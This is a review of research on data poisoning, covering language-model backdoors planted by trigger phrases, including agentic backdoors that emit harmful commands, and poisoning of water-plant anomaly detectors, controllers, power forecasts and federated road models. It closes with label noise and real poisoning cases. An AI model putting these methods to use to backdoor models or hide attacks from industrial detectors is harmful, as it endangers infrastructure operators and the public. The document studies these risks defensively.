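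The researchers tried to plant a harmless behaviour, making the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a few hundred randomly chosen word fragments. To score a model, the researchers measured how much the perplexity of its text rose when they added the trigger to a prompt. Perplexity is a standard measure of how unexpected each next fragment is, and a rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged.

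The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Training on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the largest one.

The researchers found the same pattern with a different behaviour, switching from English to German, when they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. Varying the poison rate between 0.1% and 5% made little difference once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when they fine-tuned two chat models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

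The figure of 250 documents applies to a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, tested in models of up to 13 billion parameters immediately after their first stage of training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether this backdoor would survive the later training that turns such a model into an assistant, but they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Writing 250 documents is easy, but Anthropic says in its own account of the study that an attacker's main difficulty is getting them into the training set.

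### What 2026 experiments add

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that later training on clean data did not remove a backdoor, and that larger models were more vulnerable. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion fragments of text, 0.1% of which they poisoned to plant a harmful command. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. With a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model, at 4 billion parameters, produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests. The smallest model did so on 13.1%.

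This attack needed far more than 250 documents, however. With a rarer trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on 20% of requests at the full poison rate, roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, it did so on 1.4% of requests in a single run. Because the total amount of text stayed the same, the number of poisoned documents and their share of the text fell together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

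In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples independently. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Successful backdoors were easier to conceal when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones. In those cases, 31 of 36 almost never activated without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority.

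Small classifiers can need far fewer poisoned examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a backdoor that worked about half the time with 19 poisoned examples, 3.5% of a training set of roughly 550. The classifier's accuracy on clean data barely changed. Khan and Abusaqer started at 5% of 8,000 images, or 400 poisoned images, which may already have been more than their backdoors needed. Both experiments show that a backdoor can work at these rates in a small training set, but neither held the number of poisoned examples fixed while changing their share, so they don't contradict the language-model results.

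The share of poisoned records does seem to matter in some cases. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, cite earlier work in which a backdoor planted in human ratings of a model's replies failed when less than about 5% of the ratings were poisoned. In their own experiments, they found that adding clean data can, oddly, make a backdoor stronger.

In one experiment, researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, labelled them all "7", and added correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The classifier trained on this data labelled only 9.8% of new patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as "7". When the researchers added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. Without those images, either the patch or the shape of the digit could explain the label "7". The clean images ruled out the shape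 because they showed the same digits with their correct labels.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple formula for this, where T is the fraction of the planted behaviour that appears when the trigger is present:

$$T = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The factor q runs from 0, for clean examples unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, for clean examples that match them except for the trigger and the planted behaviour. The constants c and a, which the researchers set to 1,500 and 50 for illustration, describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the trigger and to the ordinary task, respectively. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, T is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. With only 100 poisoned examples, T stays near 6% however much clean data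 there is, so the formula also implies a minimum number of poisoned examples. The formula is a rough guide, and it doesn't explain why a large enough amount of poison sometimes works with no clean data.

An operator therefore can't rely on good records to offset bad ones unless they cover the same case. Adding 61 correctly labelled photographs of cracks at the relabelled joint would raise the model's estimate back above 50%, but adding a million photographs of other structures might not raise it that far.

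## What have experiments on power, water, transport and inspection models found?

The readings from a water plant are physically related. If a tank is filling, for example, the meter on its inlet should show water flowing in. A false level reading may therefore contradict several true readings, whereas a mislabelled photograph of a digit does not contradict anything else in its dataset. Researchers have tested whether this makes infrastructure models harder to poison, and their results depend heavily on what they let the attacker know and control. The experiments all used recorded data, simulations or both, and none poisoned a model that was running real equipment.

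### Two studies of one water-treatment detector

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a scaled-down plant in Singapore that purifies water in six stages. Researchers recorded 51 sensor readings and equipment states every second over seven days of normal operation and four days in which they staged 36 attacks. In some attacks, a level sensor gives a false low reading, so the controller keeps filling a tank until it overflows.

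An autoencoder can detect such an attack. It is a neural network trained to compress a set of readings into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the originals. If its training data came only from normal operation, it reconstructs normal readings accurately and unusual ones badly. The detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction error stays above a threshold.

Operators retrain these detectors on recent readings, and that gives an attacker an opening. Someone who controls the level sensor could report the tank slightly lower than it is, wait until retraining makes that reading normal, and then report it lower still. This is the two-level problem of ordinary poisoning with two extra conditions:

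$$\min_{P}\; E\big(A;\,\theta^{*}(P)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g\big(P;\,\theta^{*}(P)\big)\le\tau \quad \text{and} \quad g\big(V;\,\theta^{*}(P)\big)\le\tau$$

Here P is the set of false readings, θ\*(P) is the detector after retraining on them, A is the planned attack and V is a set of ordinary readings. E is the reconstruction error on the attack, g is the error that the alarm uses, and τ (tau) is the alarm threshold. Under the first condition, the false readings must not set off the alarm. Under the second, ordinary readings must not either, because a burst of false alarms would make the operators suspicious.

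Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tried to poison an autoencoder in this way. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the detector, including its parameters and retraining schedule. The attacker could falsify sensor readings but could not break into the plant's internal network. They also assumed the plant retrained the detector only on readings that had raised no alarm.

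Kravchik and Shabtai tried to hide ten recorded attacks, all involving false sensor readings, by poisoning the detector's training data. They could not hide any of the attacks at full size. In most of the ten, the false reading was far outside anything in the training data. One level sensor, for example, reached 1.81 on a scale where its highest normal reading was 1. When the researchers shrank the attacks, they could hide four, but one of these was then so small that the detector missed it even without poisoning. Lowering the alarm threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 stopped that one, and adding two related sensors to the model stopped the other three. The researchers concluded that detectors of this kind "cannot easily be manipulated".

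The same group's next paper seems to reverse the earlier result. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) hid all seven of the attacks they tried from a similar autoencoder. They again had full knowledge of the detector but controlled only one sensor. When the detector examined two readings at a time, the simpler of their two methods needed 1 to 11 poisoned samples per attack, each a long stretch of false readings. When it examined 30 at a time, that method still hid six of the seven attacks, with 5 to 39 samples.

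The experiments differed in their attacks and their detectors. The 2020 paper used false readings that the plant had recorded. The dataset leaves out the true values during an attack, and the 2021 researchers could not reconstruct them well, so they applied similar shifts to normal data, with no shift larger than the sensor's whole normal range. They also dropped three of the ten earlier attacks, including two in which a flow sensor's false reading fell outside its normal range by more than 20 times the width of that range. Their detector had trained to a smaller error than the 2020 one, and its design limited the values it could output.

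Neither paper tests these changes one at a time, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Both papers did try two of the attacks on the same tank, with the same four sensors and equipment states in the model. The extra sensors blocked the poisoning in 2020 but not in 2021, probably because the 2021 simulation changed one sensor's reading and left the others at their normal values. In the recorded attacks, the real pumps and valves had responded to the false reading, so their readings may have looked unusual too. If so, the 2021 result makes the attack look somewhat easier than it would be in a working plant.

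In the 2021 paper, the researchers also found that, on artificial wave-shaped signals, they could hide almost any attack the detector's output limits allowed if they had unlimited time, but they often needed several times as much poisoned data as clean training data. In a real plant, that would mean a long period of false readings, during which an operator might notice or the process might change enough to make the poisoned data ineffective. Together, the two papers suggest that a patient attacker with complete knowledge could train such a detector to accept moderately false readings, though probably not extremely false ones.

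### Attack records in the normal data

A detector can learn to treat an attack as normal even if nobody deliberately poisons its training data. For example, a clerk could enter the wrong start time for an incident, which would put some of the incident's readings in the archive of normal operation. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) used the SWaT recordings to test the effect of such a mistake on eleven detectors. Earlier work on these detectors had concentrated on gradual poisoning during operation, but in this study the detectors trained once, on a stored archive.

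The researchers added attack records equal to 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the normal training data (1% is about 2,800 records). They chose the records at random in one test and picked those closest to the average normal reading in another. They did not poison the data used to set the alarm threshold or the data used for the final test. They rated each detector by its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attack readings that the detector catches, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

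| Detector | How it judges a reading | F1 with clean training data | Largest fall in F1 in any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence autoencoder | Error in reconstructing 30 readings in a row | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | How sparse the training records are around it | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Simple autoencoder | Error in reconstructing one reading | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-closest training record | 0.848 | 0.648 |
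| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a boundary around the normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis | Departure from the main patterns in the data | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | How few random splits separate it from other records | 0.733 | 0.000 |

The detectors that did best when trained on clean data were mostly the ones whose performance fell most when the data was poisoned. When random attack records made up 1% of the training data, the nearest-neighbour detector's score fell from 0.848 to about 0.335, and the sequence autoencoder's fell from 0.881 to about 0.440. Local outlier factor missed 14% of attack readings after clean training and about 70% or more in its worst test.

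A few attack records in the training data can make the nearest-neighbour detector miss a similar attack, because it flags a reading only if the fifth-closest training record is far away. Once the archive holds five records from a similar attack, the fifth-closest record is near, and the reading passes. The other 99% of the archive makes no difference, because none of it is close to the attack. Principal component analysis instead summarises the broad patterns in all the data, which 1% of the records barely changes.

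The test method probably exaggerates the damage. For all but one of the detectors, the researchers split the recordings at random, so an added record and a test record could come from the same attack, seconds apart. The experiment therefore shows that a detector can miss an attack whose records have leaked into its training data, but it is much weaker evidence about how a detector would handle a new kind of attack.

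In a third test, the researchers left out the attack records and instead added random noise to some of the normal readings. This hardly affected any detector, as expected with small errors in both directions. The result doesn't show that the detectors would still work if a sensor always read too low.

### Computing a controller from false records

A poisoned controller can itself cause an accident, rather than just failing to raise an alarm as a poisoned detector does. A controller is the rule that sets valves, heaters or pumps in response to readings. In data-driven control, engineers apply a series of test inputs to a system, record how it responds, and compute the controller from that record without first building a model of the physics.

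Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, studied systems that follow a linear rule:

$$x(k+1) = A\,x(k) + B\,u(k), \qquad u(k) = K\,x(k)$$

Here x(k) is the state of the system at step k, such as a set of temperatures measured relative to their targets, and u(k) is the controller's input. A and B describe the system's physics, and neither the engineers nor the attacker knows them. The engineers choose K. Together, the equations mean that each step multiplies the state by A + BK. The system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away, if each eigenvalue of that matrix (roughly, the factor by which it stretches the state in one direction) is smaller than 1 in size.

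Suppose a system's temperature error is x, the control input is u, and the next error is 0.9x + u. Without control, an error of 10 degrees shrinks to 9. An attacker rewrites the stored temperatures to fit a different rule, −1.1x + u. Engineers who work from the false record might choose u = 1.1x, which should cancel any error in one step. But on the real system the next error is 0.9x + 1.1x = 2x, so 10 degrees becomes 20, then 40.

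A different controller wouldn't help. The false record shifts the apparent factor by −2, so the true factor is always the apparent one plus 2. Any controller that looks stable has an apparent factor between −1 and 1, so its true factor is between 1 and 3. Digge and colleagues prove the same for systems with many variables. A shift of size 2 or more makes every controller that looks stable on the false record unstable in reality, but with a smaller shift some would still work.

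They tested this on a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables and a 15-step record. The design software found a controller that appeared stable, but the simulated reactor's state then grew without limit. The same happened when they added moderate measurement noise. They compared the result with the response the engineers would have predicted from the false record, not with a controller computed from clean data.

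The attacker in this experiment does not need to know the physics or the design method, but must be able to read the whole record of inputs and states and rewrite practically every stored state. In effect, the poison rate is close to 100%.

The false record may also look strange. Digge and colleagues describe the attack as difficult to detect because the altered readings still fit a single linear system, but in their simulation the false readings grew exponentially. In the one-temperature example, with no input, an error of 10 degrees would become −11, then 12.1, then about −13.3, and anyone who plotted those temperatures would suspect a problem with the sensor.

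The researchers also describe a version for data stored as separate before-and-after pairs. The attacker alters only the "after" values, and the errors do not build up. If the pairs came from one continuous run, however, each "after" value should equal the next "before" value, and the attack would break that match.

### Electricity demand and dispatch

An attacker can damage a demand forecast just by changing the numbers in one direction. *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) tests a forecasting method designed to resist such changes. The simulated attacker picks a given percentage of past loads at random and raises or lowers each by a given percentage. The paper's standard forecaster is a linear regression, which predicts load as a weighted sum of factors, with the weights chosen to minimise squared error.

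The model's forecasts respond to altered data much as a plain average would. If an attacker raises a random 20% of the recorded loads by 50%, the expected forecast rises by about 10%, regardless of the weather. The attacker needs write access to the load history but doesn't need to know the model. Forecasts that are too high waste money on unneeded generation, and ones that are too low risk a shortage.

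Poisoned temperature records can also harm load forecasts. The review *Data Poisoning* (2024) cites an earlier experiment by Liang and colleagues, who altered past loads, past temperatures, or both. All three attacks harmed the forecasts, even with detectors in place. A utility that guards its own meter data but gets weather records from elsewhere would still be exposed to this attack. The review also cites an attack on a forecaster trained by federated learning, in which some participants sent poisoned updates to the central server.

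Once operators have a forecast, they must decide which power stations to run and how hard. This is the optimal power flow problem, finding the cheapest generation that meets demand without overloading a line or generator. Operators often solve it every 15 minutes. Conventional solvers are reliable but slow, so researchers are training neural networks to imitate them.

Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025), in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, poisoned three such networks. They used 200 simulated samples from a standard test grid with 200 buses, the points where lines, generators or customers connect. Their attacker knew the training data and roughly how the network was designed. The attacker changed the demand figures by up to 75%, in whichever direction most increased the network's error, to try to make it recommend too much generation.

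The three networks handled physical limits differently. One was penalized during training for breaking them, another corrected its answers afterwards in a fixed number of steps, and the third converted every answer into one that obeyed them. Poisoning made all three less efficient. The penalized network's answers also missed the set of workable solutions by an average of about 30 on the paper's measure, and the correcting network's by about 33. Building in the limits kept all of the third network's answers workable for the grid, but did not stop poisoning from making them needlessly expensive.

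Agah and colleagues ruled out doubling a value or setting it to zero because an operator would notice, and judged a 75% change hard to spot because most of the numbers in their data were small. But a control-room engineer would surely question a figure for a city's demand in megawatts that was 75% too high. The experiment is better evidence of how the three designs fail than of how likely such an attack is to succeed. The researchers do identify a realistic weak point, the transfer of training data from the simulation software to the program that trains the network.

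### Road photographs from a fleet of vehicles

A car that recognises standing water ahead can slow down before reaching it. Carmakers could train a model to recognise the water by federated learning, without collecting the vehicles' photographs. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Safeguarding Federated Learning-based Road Condition Classification*, tested what happens when some vehicles use false labels.

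The researchers divided real photographs from vehicle cameras unevenly among 40 simulated vehicles, since a car in the mountains meets different roads from one in a city. In each of 60 rounds, the server chose eight vehicles at random and averaged their updates. Twelve of the 40 vehicles were malicious and relabelled "water" as "dry" in the friction test, "gravel" as "asphalt" in the surface test, and "severely uneven" as "smooth" in the unevenness test. The attackers agreed on which label to change, but they needed no knowledge of the model and altered no images.

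Across three kinds of neural network, recall for the targeted condition (the share of photographs of it that the model classified correctly) fell by about 23 percentage points, while overall accuracy fell by only 4 to 5 points. With one of the networks, the researchers also varied the number of malicious vehicles.

| Share of vehicles that were malicious | Friction: overall accuracy | Friction: recall for "water" | Unevenness: overall accuracy | Unevenness: recall for "severely uneven" |
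|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.4% | 80.2% | 74.5% | 72.3% |
| 20% | 85.4% | 68.0% | 71.2% | 60.5% |
| 30% | 84.4% | 60.1% | 70.3% | 52.7% |
| 40% | 83.4% | 54.8% | 64.5% | 36.4% |

The problem is hard to see in the overall accuracy figures because the friction test has six road conditions. If each is about equally common, a 20-point fall in accuracy on one of them lowers the overall figure by only about 3 points. A carmaker that monitored overall accuracy might blame bad weather for a fall from 87.4% to 84.4%, while the model failed to recognise about 40% of the wet roads in the test, compared with 20% before.

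The random choice of vehicles may partly explain how 30% of them could have this much effect when the other 70% labelled their photographs correctly. Each round uses eight of the 40 vehicles, and in about one round in six, at least four of those eight will be among the 12 malicious ones. The photographs are also spread unevenly, so in some rounds the malicious vehicles may hold most of the pictures of water.

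The paper also reports that attack success rates rose by 36 to 44 percentage points, but the recall figures are a safer guide because the success rates are harder to interpret. For some of the networks, the success rate and the recall add up to more than 100%, which would be impossible if the success rate were the share of the same photographs that the model assigned to the attackers' chosen label.

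In *FedTrident*, Liu and Papadimitratos (2026) repeated the attack on six kinds of neural network, with 100 simulated vehicles, 30 of them malicious, and again found that it badly damaged undefended models. They also ran the networks on a small computer suitable for a car, but only to measure speed and memory use, and no vehicle drove with a poisoned model.

The assumption that 30% of the vehicles in a fleet are malicious is demanding, because an attacker would need to compromise thousands of cars or find one flaw that affects a whole model line. Reaching 30% is easier in a smaller group. If ten towns trained a road-damage model together and three of them used the same careless labelling contractor, 30% of the participants could contribute bad labels without anyone intending harm.

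### Mobile networks, traffic and bridges

Mobile operators are beginning to use AI to allocate radio capacity and save energy. Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, set out how poisoning could affect those models, but they ran their experiment on an image classifier rather than on mobile network data. They poisoned between 5% and 40% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of things like cats and lorries, and measured how well one defence worked and how much electricity it used. With that defence, the attack caused the intended errors less than 1% of the time at poison rates up to 15%, and 28% of the time at 40%. The results are little evidence of how a model that allocates radio capacity would respond to false traffic data.

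None of these experiments trained a model on traffic counts, on meter readings from customers who steal electricity, or on vibration data from bridges, so their results apply to those systems only by analogy. Some of the analogies are fairly close. A bridge monitor that learns how a sound structure vibrates works much like the SWaT detectors, and might classify damage as normal if its training data included readings from a damaged bridge. A customer who steals electricity controls one meter, as the attacker in the water experiments controls one sensor. But a bridge also moves with temperature and traffic, and a household's demand is much less regular than a water plant's flows. Either difference could make poisoning easier or harder.

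### What the attackers had to know and control

| Experiment | Data | What the attacker knew | What the attacker controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kravchik and Shabtai | Recordings from a test plant | Everything about the detector | Readings from the attacked sensor | Hid none of ten attacks at full size, and four when shrunk |
| Kravchik and colleagues | Plant recordings with simulated attacks | Everything about the detector | One sensor | Hid all seven attacks in the easiest setting |
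| Ozbek and colleagues | Recordings from a test plant | The general type of data and detector | Attack records equal to 1–10% of the normal data | Cut some F1 scores by more than half at 1%, and barely changed others |
| Digge and colleagues | Simulated reactor | The stored inputs and states, but not the physics or the design method | Practically every stored state | Made the reactor unstable |
| Agah and colleagues | Simulated power grid | The training data and roughly the network's design | Demand figures, by up to 75% | Made three networks less efficient, and two of them recommend unworkable solutions |
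| Liu and Papadimitratos | Real photographs, simulated vehicles | Which label to change | Labels in 30% of vehicles | Cut recall for the targeted condition by about 23 points |

Attackers who knew little about a system generally had to control a large share of its data or equipment. The attacker in the water experiments could use a single sensor but needed complete knowledge of the detector and its retraining schedule. Kravchik and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that states often carry out attacks on industrial plants and can afford the research. The attacker who knew nothing about the reactor's physics had to rewrite almost the whole record, and the one who knew nothing about the road model had to control 30% of the fleet.

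The main exception is the work by Ozbek and colleagues, where attack records equal to 1% of the normal data ruined several detectors, with no calculation needed. Someone would still need records of a real attack and a way to get them into the archive. Both would be difficult for an outsider, but an employee could add such records by accident by mislabelling an incident. This result is therefore the most relevant to a plant that has no particular reason to expect sabotage.

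In each experiment, the researchers assumed that the poisoned data would reach the training set and that nobody would remove it first. They also knew when training would take place, or ran it themselves.

### What plausible readings rule out

Physical limits constrained several of these attacks. A water level reading can't be correct if it exceeds the tank's capacity, so a plant can reject it before training. Kravchik and colleagues built a similar limit into the detector. Normal readings ran from −0.5 to 0.5, and the design kept every output between −1 and 1, so poisoning could not train the detector to reconstruct a value outside that range. A limit on the readings would also have caught the reactor attack in a long enough record, because the false states kept growing. A range check might have removed some of the attack records that Ozbek and colleagues added, because SWaT's attacks often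 pushed a sensor beyond its usual values.

An attacker can adapt by staying within the limits. If a tank is 90% full, a false reading of 40% is plausible and passes any range check. It may still fail a comparison with the flow meters if they don't show the missing water leaving the tank. To pass that check, the attacker also needs to falsify the flow readings so that they match the level at every step. Kravchik and colleagues point out that this may be easier than it sounds, because related sensors often sit in the same place, have the same protection and come from the same supplier.

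Changes to demand data are harder to rule out. Raising a 3 a.m. reading by 50% may only bring it to an ordinary afternoon level, so a single upper limit for the whole day would miss it. Separate limits for each hour and season would catch more, but they would have to allow for heat waves, when a false low reading does the most harm.

Labels have no physical range, so a check for implausible values cannot catch a wrong label. "Dry" is a valid label for a road, even if the road in a particular photograph is wet. Somebody has to look at the photograph or compare the label with another source, such as a rainfall record or data from a second car on the same road.

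## What has gone wrong in practice, and how likely is a deliberate attack?

A second person who checks a photograph will fix a wrong label only if they judge the photograph correctly. Trained bridge inspectors often disagree about the same structure, and developers already train models on their records. Some infrastructure staff have also falsified records, for reasons unrelated to AI. Examples of deliberate poisoning outside the laboratory are much harder to find.

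### How far bridge inspectors disagree

US inspectors rate a bridge's deck, superstructure and substructure from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges, Volume I* (2001) was the US Federal Highway Administration's first comprehensive study of these inspections. In it, 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies carried out ten tasks on seven test bridges. Each main part received between four and five different ratings on average. The researchers also set their own reference rating for each part. The table shows how many inspectors gave each rating to six of the decks, as reprinted in *Consistency of the New York State Bridge Inspection Program* (Agrawal, Washer and Gong, 2013).

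| Reference rating | Rated 3 or lower | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Rated 6 | Rated 7 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 27 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 20 | 9 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 13 | 13 | 21 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 17 | 24 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 44 |

Only one rating for a deck can be right. On the first deck, 27 of the 49 inspectors chose the most common rating, 6, so at least 22 were wrong whatever the true condition was. Across all the main parts, FHWA calculated that at least 48% of the ratings were wrong. If the reference ratings were correct, 58% were wrong.

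These errors did not cancel out, because inspectors tended to rate parts in good condition too low and parts in poor condition too high. On the national scale, 4 means "poor" and 5 means "fair". The three decks with a reference rating of 4 received 145 ratings, of which 93 were 5 or higher and only six were below 4. A model that learned those label frequencies would estimate a 36% chance that such a deck was poor. With a 50% alarm threshold, it would flag none of the three.

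The inspectors did even worse at finding small cracks. In one task they examined a steel bridge from a boom lift, more than 15 metres above the ground. The researchers knew of seven places where the welds showed signs of cracking. The inspectors had 304 chances to report one and did so 12 times, or 3.9%. In the earlier example of the relabelled joint, an attacker had to mark 51 of 100 cracks as "sound" before the model missed them. If the labels came from inspections like this one, about 96 of 100 cracks would be marked "sound" without an attacker. That comparison may be too harsh, because an ordinary photograph might not show such small cracks, and then both the inspector and the model would have little evidence to use.

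A developer can't solve the problem by keeping only senior inspectors' records. FHWA found that experience and registration as a professional engineer had little to do with inspectors' ratings. Fear of traffic, close-up eyesight and feeling rushed were more closely related to the ratings. Inspectors who found weld cracks tended to spend longer on the inspection and to inspect fewer bridges a year.

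The study is 25 years old, but later ones have also found wide disagreement. *Quality of Element-Level Bridge Inspection Data* covers a more detailed system, which the US has required on its main highways since 2014. Inspectors using it estimate how much of each element is damaged, such as how many feet of a girder have corroded. In most cases the standard deviation of their estimates was more than half the average, and often it was more than the average. So if inspectors put the corrosion on a girder at 10 feet on average, estimates of 5 and 15 feet would be unremarkable. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Steel Bridge Members*, Campbell analysed 30 hands-on inspections of full-size specimens with known fatigue cracks. Performance varied widely, and the inspectors' characteristics and working conditions explained little of the variation. Results still varied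 a lot when inspectors used drones.

New York's bridge ratings seem to be more consistent. Agrawal and colleagues sent 21 teams to the same four bridges and calculated a team consistency of about 98% on the state's own seven-point scale. They used a different measure from FHWA, so the two results can't be compared directly, but there is reason to expect a real difference because all the teams worked under one state's rules, with a manual that includes photographs of each condition. Even so, the teams varied more when they rated bridges on the national scale. In at least one case, a team recommended removing a warning flag from a bridge, and 11 days later another team recommended keeping it.

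### What disagreement does to a model's labels

Engineers already train models on these ratings. In July 2026, the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) described bridge-management software from the engineering firm HDR that is trained on the public National Bridge Inventory and forecasts each bridge's future condition. Its developer, Maryam Bostani, first had to clean the data. Some bridges' identification numbers had changed, a few of them several times, so Bostani wrote programs to combine each bridge's separate records into one history.

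That repairs the histories but leaves the ratings as the inspectors wrote them. HDR sensibly tested its models on the most recent five to ten years of data, which it had held back, but inspectors wrote those ratings too. If inspectors rated poor decks too highly in 2010 and still do, a model that reproduces their error will pass the test.

Disagreement among inspectors also limits how well a good model can score. By FHWA's figures, a model that always gave the reference rating would match only 42% of the inspectors' ratings. A developer who trusted the score might prefer a worse model that had learned the inspectors' habits.

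Varghese, Gao and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *BridgeEQA*, a test for AI systems built from 200 bridge inspection reports in Vermont. They call exact matches between human inspectors "noisy", so they also count an AI system's rating as correct if it is within one point of the inspector's. To justify this, they cite studies in which inspectors usually agreed that closely. FHWA, however, predicted that only 68% of ratings would fall within one point of the average. Under the one-point allowance, a system can also rate a poor deck as fair and still be marked correct.

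People labelling photographs differ over what counts as a crack and how severe it is, according to *Deep Learning for Crack Detection* (2025), a review of the field. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), which introduces a large set of labelled infrastructure photographs, reports that when several non-experts marked the defects in the same images, their "recognition quality" was 25%. This means roughly that they agreed on only a quarter of the defects. Where they agreed that there was a defect, their outlines overlapped by about 68%.

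The researchers then paid a vendor to label the images, and reviewers trained by experts checked a tenth of each batch. They sent a batch back if more than 10% of the defects in the sample were missing or false. In the batches they accepted, they corrected only the errors in the sample, so a batch with an 8% error rate would have kept most of its errors. The cases they still found ambiguous were mainly dark lines that could be cracks or shadows.

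Sometimes a label contradicts the evidence filed with it. *Accurate Inspections*, a memo by Bohnsack (2025) to Wisconsin's certified bridge inspectors, gives two examples. One report had photographs of failed prestressing strands, the steel cables that keep a concrete girder in compression, but listed none of the girder as severely damaged. Another described long stretches of a steel culvert that had rusted through, but also listed nothing as severe. Training a model on such reports would give it examples of broken strands paired with a mild label. The more urgent problem is that a "severe" entry should have triggered a structural review, and Bohnsack calls the omission a public safety concern. The state noticed the discrepancies while processing applications for bridge funding. Bohnsack suggests that inspectors may have misunderstood the category, and does not accuse anyone of lying.

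### Records that people falsified

Some bad data has come from people who lied. In July 2016 a Washington Metro train derailed near East Falls Church station in Virginia, on track where decayed wooden ties no longer held the rails the right distance apart. The transit agency then found that track inspectors had been falsifying their records, and fired some and disciplined others.

In England, the water regulator Ofwat found in 2019 that Southern Water had manipulated the sampling of its treated sewage between 2010 and 2017. Staff arranged for some treatment works to have no outflow when a sample was due, so there was nothing to test. This made the works look better than they were and helped the company avoid penalties. Southern Water agreed to pay £126 million in penalties and customer rebates.

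The two cases would affect a model differently. A made-up track measurement is a false record, which somebody could in principle expose by measuring the track. Southern Water's trick instead left gaps in the data. Because the bad days were the ones likely to be missing, the archive would make the works look too clean even if every remaining sample were accurate, and a program that checked each value would find nothing wrong.

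No AI model trained on the records appears in either set of findings, so harm to a model can only be inferred. If someone did train a model on them, that inference is fairly safe, because both kinds of falsification push the data in one direction, which averaging does not correct. The people involved wanted to save work or avoid a penalty, which are far more common motives than a wish to sabotage a model.

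### Attempts to poison AI systems in use

Deliberate poisoning has worked at least once on a system in public use. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. As Hershkovitz recounts, users coordinated to feed it racist and inflammatory messages, and it began to produce them itself. Tay was an unusually easy target because strangers could add to its training data and the results appeared within hours.

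Tay is one of four cases that Hershkovitz's memorandum presents as prominent real-world poisoning, but two of the others are research. One is a study of Wikipedia and the LAION image lists by Carlini and colleagues, who measured how an attacker could insert false material but did not insert any. The other, on the blood-thinning drug warfarin, is a 2018 experiment in which small changes to medical data caused a model to make errors.

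The fourth case is the Pravda network, a Russian-linked group of websites that has placed manipulated content on the open web and in several language editions of Wikipedia. There is no doubt about the attempt, but its effect on training is less clear. Summarising the case, Hershkovitz says only that the material "may later be scraped" into training data or found by a model's search system. Those two outcomes would look much the same to a user. To show that the network had poisoned a model, someone would have to get the model to repeat one of the network's claims with search turned off, and then rule out other sources for it.

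The Poison Fountain campaign, which began in January 2026, is more open about its aims. Its organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to damage it, according to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026). They ask website owners to include hidden links to faulty computer code, hoping that AI companies' crawlers will collect it. An unnamed participant told the technology news site *The Register* that the people behind the campaign work for major US AI companies. When Landymore wrote, about a week after the launch, nobody knew how many sites had joined or whether the companies could easily filter out the code.

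The campaign might not do much. Landymore describes Poison Fountain's code as having ordinary bugs and no trigger, unlike the 250 backdoor documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Correct code in the training data would therefore dilute its effect, and the buggy code would have to make up a far larger share of that data to make a model worse overall. Even if the campaign succeeded, it would affect a utility indirectly, perhaps through a coding assistant that its contractors use, and would not change what a crack detector has learned about cracks.

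None of Hershkovitz's four cases involves a model for power, water, transport or inspection. The memorandum's chapter on infrastructure describes what poisoning could do, such as leaving a grid short of power in a heat wave, but does not identify a grid where this happened. Four chosen examples can't replace a search of incident databases, court records and regulators' files, so they don't establish that no infrastructure model has ever been poisoned. But they suggest that there was no well-known case to include, since one would have strengthened the memorandum's argument that the danger is real.

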